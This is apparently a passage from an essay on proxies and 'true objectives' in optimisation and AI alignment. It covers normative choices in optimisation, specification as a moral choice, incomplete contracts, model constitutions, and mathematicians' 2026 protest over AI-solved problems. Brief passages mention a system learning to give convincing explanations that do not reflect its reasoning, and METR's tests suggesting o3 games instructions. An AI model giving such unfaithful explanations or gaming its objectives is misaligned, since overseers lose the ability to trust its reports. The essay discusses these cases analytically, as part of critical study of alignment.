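The standard picture requires a single scale because V gives every outcome a number, but the warning about proxies can hold without one, across a range of acceptable valuations.

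The picture does not need the historical claim that the true objective V came before the proxy U. To say that U has drifted from V, one must hold V fixed and not define it as whatever U measures. A person who comes to dislike hashtags after seeing a description full of them can apply that standard to descriptions she approved an hour earlier. Words such as "lost" and "drifted" do suggest that people held an objective from the start, but Hoskin's history of the examination mark, in which "is" and "ought" arrived together, gives reason to doubt this.

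At least in theory, a reader can also accept the picture without thinking that anyone has a right to state the objective, because Neth's theorem holds for any V that meets its condition. The word "true" suggests otherwise, because a true objective seems to bind people who do not share it. In practice, a company that trains a model needs the power to set an objective, whether or not it has the right.

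The formulas also leave out people's reasons for departing from an objective. Suppose a hospital manager falsifies a waiting time so that doctors can finish treating a very sick patient before seeing one who is close to the four-hour limit. The health ministry would call this gaming, while the manager might call it a protest against a bad target. U rises and the ministry's V falls under either description. Calling it gaming means adopting the measurer's point of view, which the proxy-and-true-objective picture doesn't require. John and colleagues put "gamed" in quotation marks for a similar reason, since soldiers or citizens who exploit an incentive scheme may be responding rationally to it.

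In the 1990s Philip Agre, an AI researcher who became a critic of his field, argued that AI researchers used terms such as "planning" in both a precise technical sense and a loose everyday one. This made it easy to mistake a program that executed plans for an explanation of how people act. He wanted people who build systems to examine the assumptions in their vocabulary as part of the work. "Objective" also has a technical sense, a formula to maximise, and an everyday one, what somebody is trying to achieve. A researcher who has defined a formula and called it the true objective can easily forget that nobody has shown it to be an objective in the everyday sense.

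### Moral choices inside an optimisation

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) look for such assumptions in every part of an optimisation problem. Besides an objective, a problem has decision variables, which someone can change, and constraints, which rule out some choices. An analyst who optimises the size of a regulatory fine treats it as a number that one decision-maker can set. Real fines result from long bureaucratic and deliberative processes, so the analyst has already set aside the question of who should decide.

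It can also matter whether a value goes into the objective or the constraints. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private company maximises profit and has to offer some access to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency maximises access within a budget. As an invented example, suppose the busy routes earn $6 million a year and each poor neighbourhood costs $1 million to serve. A company whose contract requires three neighbourhoods will serve three and keep $3 million, while an agency that only has to break even will serve six. The choice has consequences once somebody maximises one of the requirements. Herbert Simon's hospital manager, by contrast, could call any of her requirements the goal because she only wanted a plan that met them all.

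Laufer and colleagues identify six problems that people who use optimisation tend to neglect. The last column below adds to their account what a critic would have to know to object.

| Neglected problem | Example | What a critic has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values | A shirt company buys the cheapest cloth and ignores dangerous conditions at the factory that makes it | That workers' safety counts for something |
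| Badly drawn decisions | A transport authority sets road tolls and carpool lanes separately, although each affects the other | How the two decisions interact |
| Several agents treated as one | A board without union members puts dividends ahead of pay | That the workers' interests count |
| Mislabelling and mismeasurement | A health programme ranks patients by predicted cost instead of need, and so recommends less care for Black patients | That the programme was meant for people in need |
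| Faulty solution steps | An analyst solves an easier problem and calls the answer optimal | What the original problem was |
| "Optimal" as a justification | A manager calls a staffing plan optimal without naming a goal | Only that the manager named no goal |

One of their examples of mismeasurement, a case of the regressional effect, comes from finance. Harry Markowitz devised a method for choosing the best mix of investments, but investors who tried it did worse than people who split their money equally. The method put too much money into the assets whose returns the investors had estimated least accurately.

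The phrase "misspecified values" suggests that a correct specification exists. Laufer and colleagues sometimes write as though it does, as when they describe using a proxy in place of "a true underlying value", but most of their examples don't depend on that assumption. A map that leaves out a river is wrong even if no single map of the region is best. The shirt company's calculation gives workers' safety a weight of zero, and a critic can know that zero is unacceptable without knowing the right number. The transport example is harder because a critic who says the city should have made access its objective needs a view about how much access is worth compared with money, and people who value both may disagree.

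Their last problem shows that calling a plan "optimal" does little to justify it. If an analyst swaps "maximise" for "minimise", the worst plan becomes the optimal one. More generally, someone who has already made a decision can choose options and an objective that make it optimal. A reader of the finished model can't tell whether its designer left out a value through carelessness or on purpose.

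### Is a utility function a moral choice?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) calls the assumption that human values take the form of a utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". He starts from Hume's point that facts about what people do cannot by themselves establish what they ought to do. A researcher may reply that the data only fill in the details of an assumed utility function, but Spizzirri answers that this moves the moral premise into the assumption. He also cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for a researcher to estimate.

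This is convincing for some uses of a utility function and not for others. An economist who fits one to shopping data to forecast sales makes an assumption that may be false, but it is hardly a moral one. The assumption becomes moral when somebody uses the function to decide what happens to people, as the planners did with their scores for Orme Dam.

Researchers can avoid a single scale by keeping several scores and rejecting only the options that are worse on all of them. Spizzirri thinks this merely postpones the problem, because the system still has to act, and for that it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. He regards an arbitrary choice as giving up the claim to be aligned, which goes too far. Someone torn between law and music who tosses a coin has not acted against their values, and the toss does not commit them to any rate of exchange between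 money and art. His worry is better founded when a system makes thousands of such choices. If they consistently favour one outcome, as when Steiner's system broke every tie in favour of paperclips, they amount to a weighting that nobody chose.

Spizzirri mainly criticizes what he calls closed specification, in which a statement of values stops changing in response to the activity it governs. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to write clear, convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean explaining clearly or explaining accurately, and the original training did not distinguish the two. He thinks retraining on new data would not fix this if the people supplying the data still used the old concept.

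Spizzirri distinguishes four things that can be closed: a model's parameters, its objective, human oversight of it, and the concepts through which it interprets values. A system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. By this test, a company that trains a new reward model every month replaces one closed specification with another. Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. For autonomous systems, he wants an open specification, in which the objective and concepts develop through constant interaction with people.

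Spizzirri concedes that an open system's values might diverge from human ones, that somebody might manipulate them, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a closed specification. He thinks these risks are manageable because people can observe how the values develop, as psychologists do with children. But psychologists can tell healthy moral development from unhealthy because they already have some idea of what a decent adult is like. One of his own tests is whether an open system converges on "genuinely moral structure" and not on maximising a proxy. Applying that test requires a standard that did not come from the system.

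### The standards that critics use

Other critics also use the vocabulary they criticise. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) denies that alignment has a single objective and calls it a political problem of balancing legitimate claims, but in the next paragraph he warns against optimising a proxy instead of "the true objective (human flourishing)". Spizzirri announces a theorem about systems that lose their "true evaluative target". Sociologists rarely write V, but those who describe a measure as distorting an institution must have some idea of what the institution would be like without the distortion.

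The best defence of the picture is that nobody can criticise a measure without a standard. People who decline to state an objective still act on one. The engineers who first planned Orme Dam wrote down no weight for the Yavapai, but a formula that gave the Yavapai a weight of zero would have been easier to attack. A modeller can also use the true objective V conditionally, by showing that a machine did harm if beauty matters at least a certain amount, and let readers decide whether it does.

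The defence shows that critics need a standard, but the standard need not look like V. People could condemn what happened at Bristol Eye Hospital without knowing how many weeks of waiting were worth one person's sight. A sociologist who reports gaming may need even less. Espeland and Sauder could see that moving weak applicants into part-time programmes was a way round the magazine's formula just by knowing what the magazine was trying to count. They did not have to endorse the formula or decide how good the schools were.

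For Ullman and Bridgers, the standard is what people understand a request to mean. They thought that Hanoi's villagers probably knew what the officials wanted. They also imagine a landlord who asks a tenant to "do some weeding", and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. This example involves no score that fails to capture a complicated goal. Listeners constantly work out what speakers want from ambiguous words, and engineers do the same when they read an objective function. Engineers infer the intended goal so readily that they may not notice they have given the machine something else.

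Their account suggests saying "you know what I mean" instead of writing longer instructions. The phrase reminds a determined child of what both sides already understand, whereas each added caveat gives the child another loophole. They did not expect this to help with a machine that only optimises a formula. METR's tests of o3 suggest it may not be enough even for a model that can interpret requests.

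People can also understand a request without accepting it. A Hanoi villager could know exactly what the French wanted and see no reason to give it to them. Shared understanding is enough to establish that someone evaded a request, but not that they were obliged to comply.

### Settling hard cases as they arise

People often work together without ranking every outcome in advance. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract that does not cover every circumstance. A contract to carry boxes across a room may not mention a vase in the way. A human worker walks around it because law and custom fill the gap, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. On this view, developers should expect any reward function to have gaps and try to give AI systems access to the norms and institutions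 that fill such gaps for people.

Judges routinely do this kind of work. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes a judge who starts from written rules, looks at how courts decided earlier cases, and may find that several answers fit equally well. She then has to choose on grounds of justice or policy, and her reasons guide later judges. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought such gaps arise because lawmakers don't know what will happen and because their aims are partly unsettled, which he called "relative indeterminacy of aim". For example, a council that bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet may never have considered a child's electric toy car. Hart thought the council has to choose between quiet and play when the case comes up, and that this choice makes its original aim more definite. Before that choice, a reward model trained on the council's earlier decisions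 would still give the toy car a score, even though there was not yet a fact about the council's aim for it to predict.

Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. Ronald Dworkin, one of the theorists Caputo draws on, held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the existing law. A judge who follows Dworkin is looking for something rather like V.

Companies now write constitutions for their models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the revisions. In a much longer constitution published in January 2026, the company explains its reasons, sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies on the model's judgement. Spizzirri objects that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it. Training then produces some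 balance between the two, but even the designers cannot read that balance from the model's parameters. Explanations and examples can narrow the range of balances a reader would accept, as precedents do in law, but they do not remove the problem.

None of these methods needs a complete V, but they all need someone with the authority to decide, which the standard picture does not require. A court has to decide what the contract implied, and a judge has to choose between quiet and play. The losing side in court can at least read the judge's reasons and usually appeal. A user who dislikes how a model weighed helpfulness against harm has no similar right, and the company that wrote the constitution decides when to change it.

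### The mathematicians' declaration

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal applied the idea of a proxy to their own work. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Three days later, the medallists issued a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Tao, one of the medallists, published the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

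Part of this is a claim about evidence. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. When an AI system solves a problem and its owner rushes to announce the result, the solution is weaker evidence that anybody understands more. The medallists add that mass-producing solutions could damage the process by which mathematicians develop and pass on ideas. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) also fears that understanding could stall if universities do not adapt, but argues that it can also deepen while producing new mathematics depends on it less. Litt and the medallists agree that human understanding matters, so they could settle their disagreement by observing whether it stalls or deepens.

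The other part is a claim about what mathematics is for. Bill Thurston, an earlier Fields medallist, had stated this goal before a machine beat the medallists to a prize, writing that the "product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quoted that line in April. In June, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) also named human understanding as the primary goal. Harris had co-written the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a community initiative that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. Tao regretted that the medallists had no time for a similar consultation, but they still write about the goals of "the mathematical community" as a whole.

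Many mathematicians agreed with them. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the declaration's website listed more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September. But only supporters sign a declaration, so we can't tell from the total how many mathematicians disagree.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers declined to sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that people learn a great deal from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better as a result. But he objects to calling understanding the primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others seek understanding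 because it helps them solve problems, and for them the medallists have the proxy and the objective the wrong way round. Gowers thinks having both kinds of mathematician has been good for the field, and he does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is "wrong".

Others accept the goal but interpret it differently. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, whose response appears beside Doğan's, points out that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. They now accept computer-assisted proofs, and they rely on a classification of finite simple groups whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are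 Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. If the aim of mathematics is partly theirs to choose, they cannot settle it just by studying what it has been in the past.

Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding people for publishing them. The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar complaint in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), arguing that mathematicians themselves set the prize problems as a benchmark and never excluded computers. He adds that nobody wrote a letter of protest when Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved one of the seven problems. The medallists have a good answer about Perelman, since his proof contained new methods that other mathematicians spent years working through.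 Their answer about the rewards is weaker, because one would expect prizes and jobs to go to whoever solved a problem first whether the profession wanted understanding and chose a convenient proxy or cared about winning.

The word "misalignment" is also a difficulty because it implies that AI companies ought to serve mathematicians' goal. OpenAI's solution showed the world what its models could do, so by a company's standards nothing had gone wrong. Doğan responds "Well, of course" to the news that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals. Perhaps the companies should serve the mathematicians' goal, since their systems learned from generations of mathematicians' work. But that is a claim about what the companies owe, and comparing problems solved with understanding gained could not establish it.

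Some of the medallists' complaints do not depend on what the primary goal is. These complaints are about hurried announcements that leave no time to write up a proof properly, isolate its new ideas or credit earlier work. A careful explanation and full citations make a result better for a mathematician who cares mainly about understanding, and no worse for one who cares mainly about solutions. But they take longer to produce, which matters to a company that wants to announce its result before a rival does.
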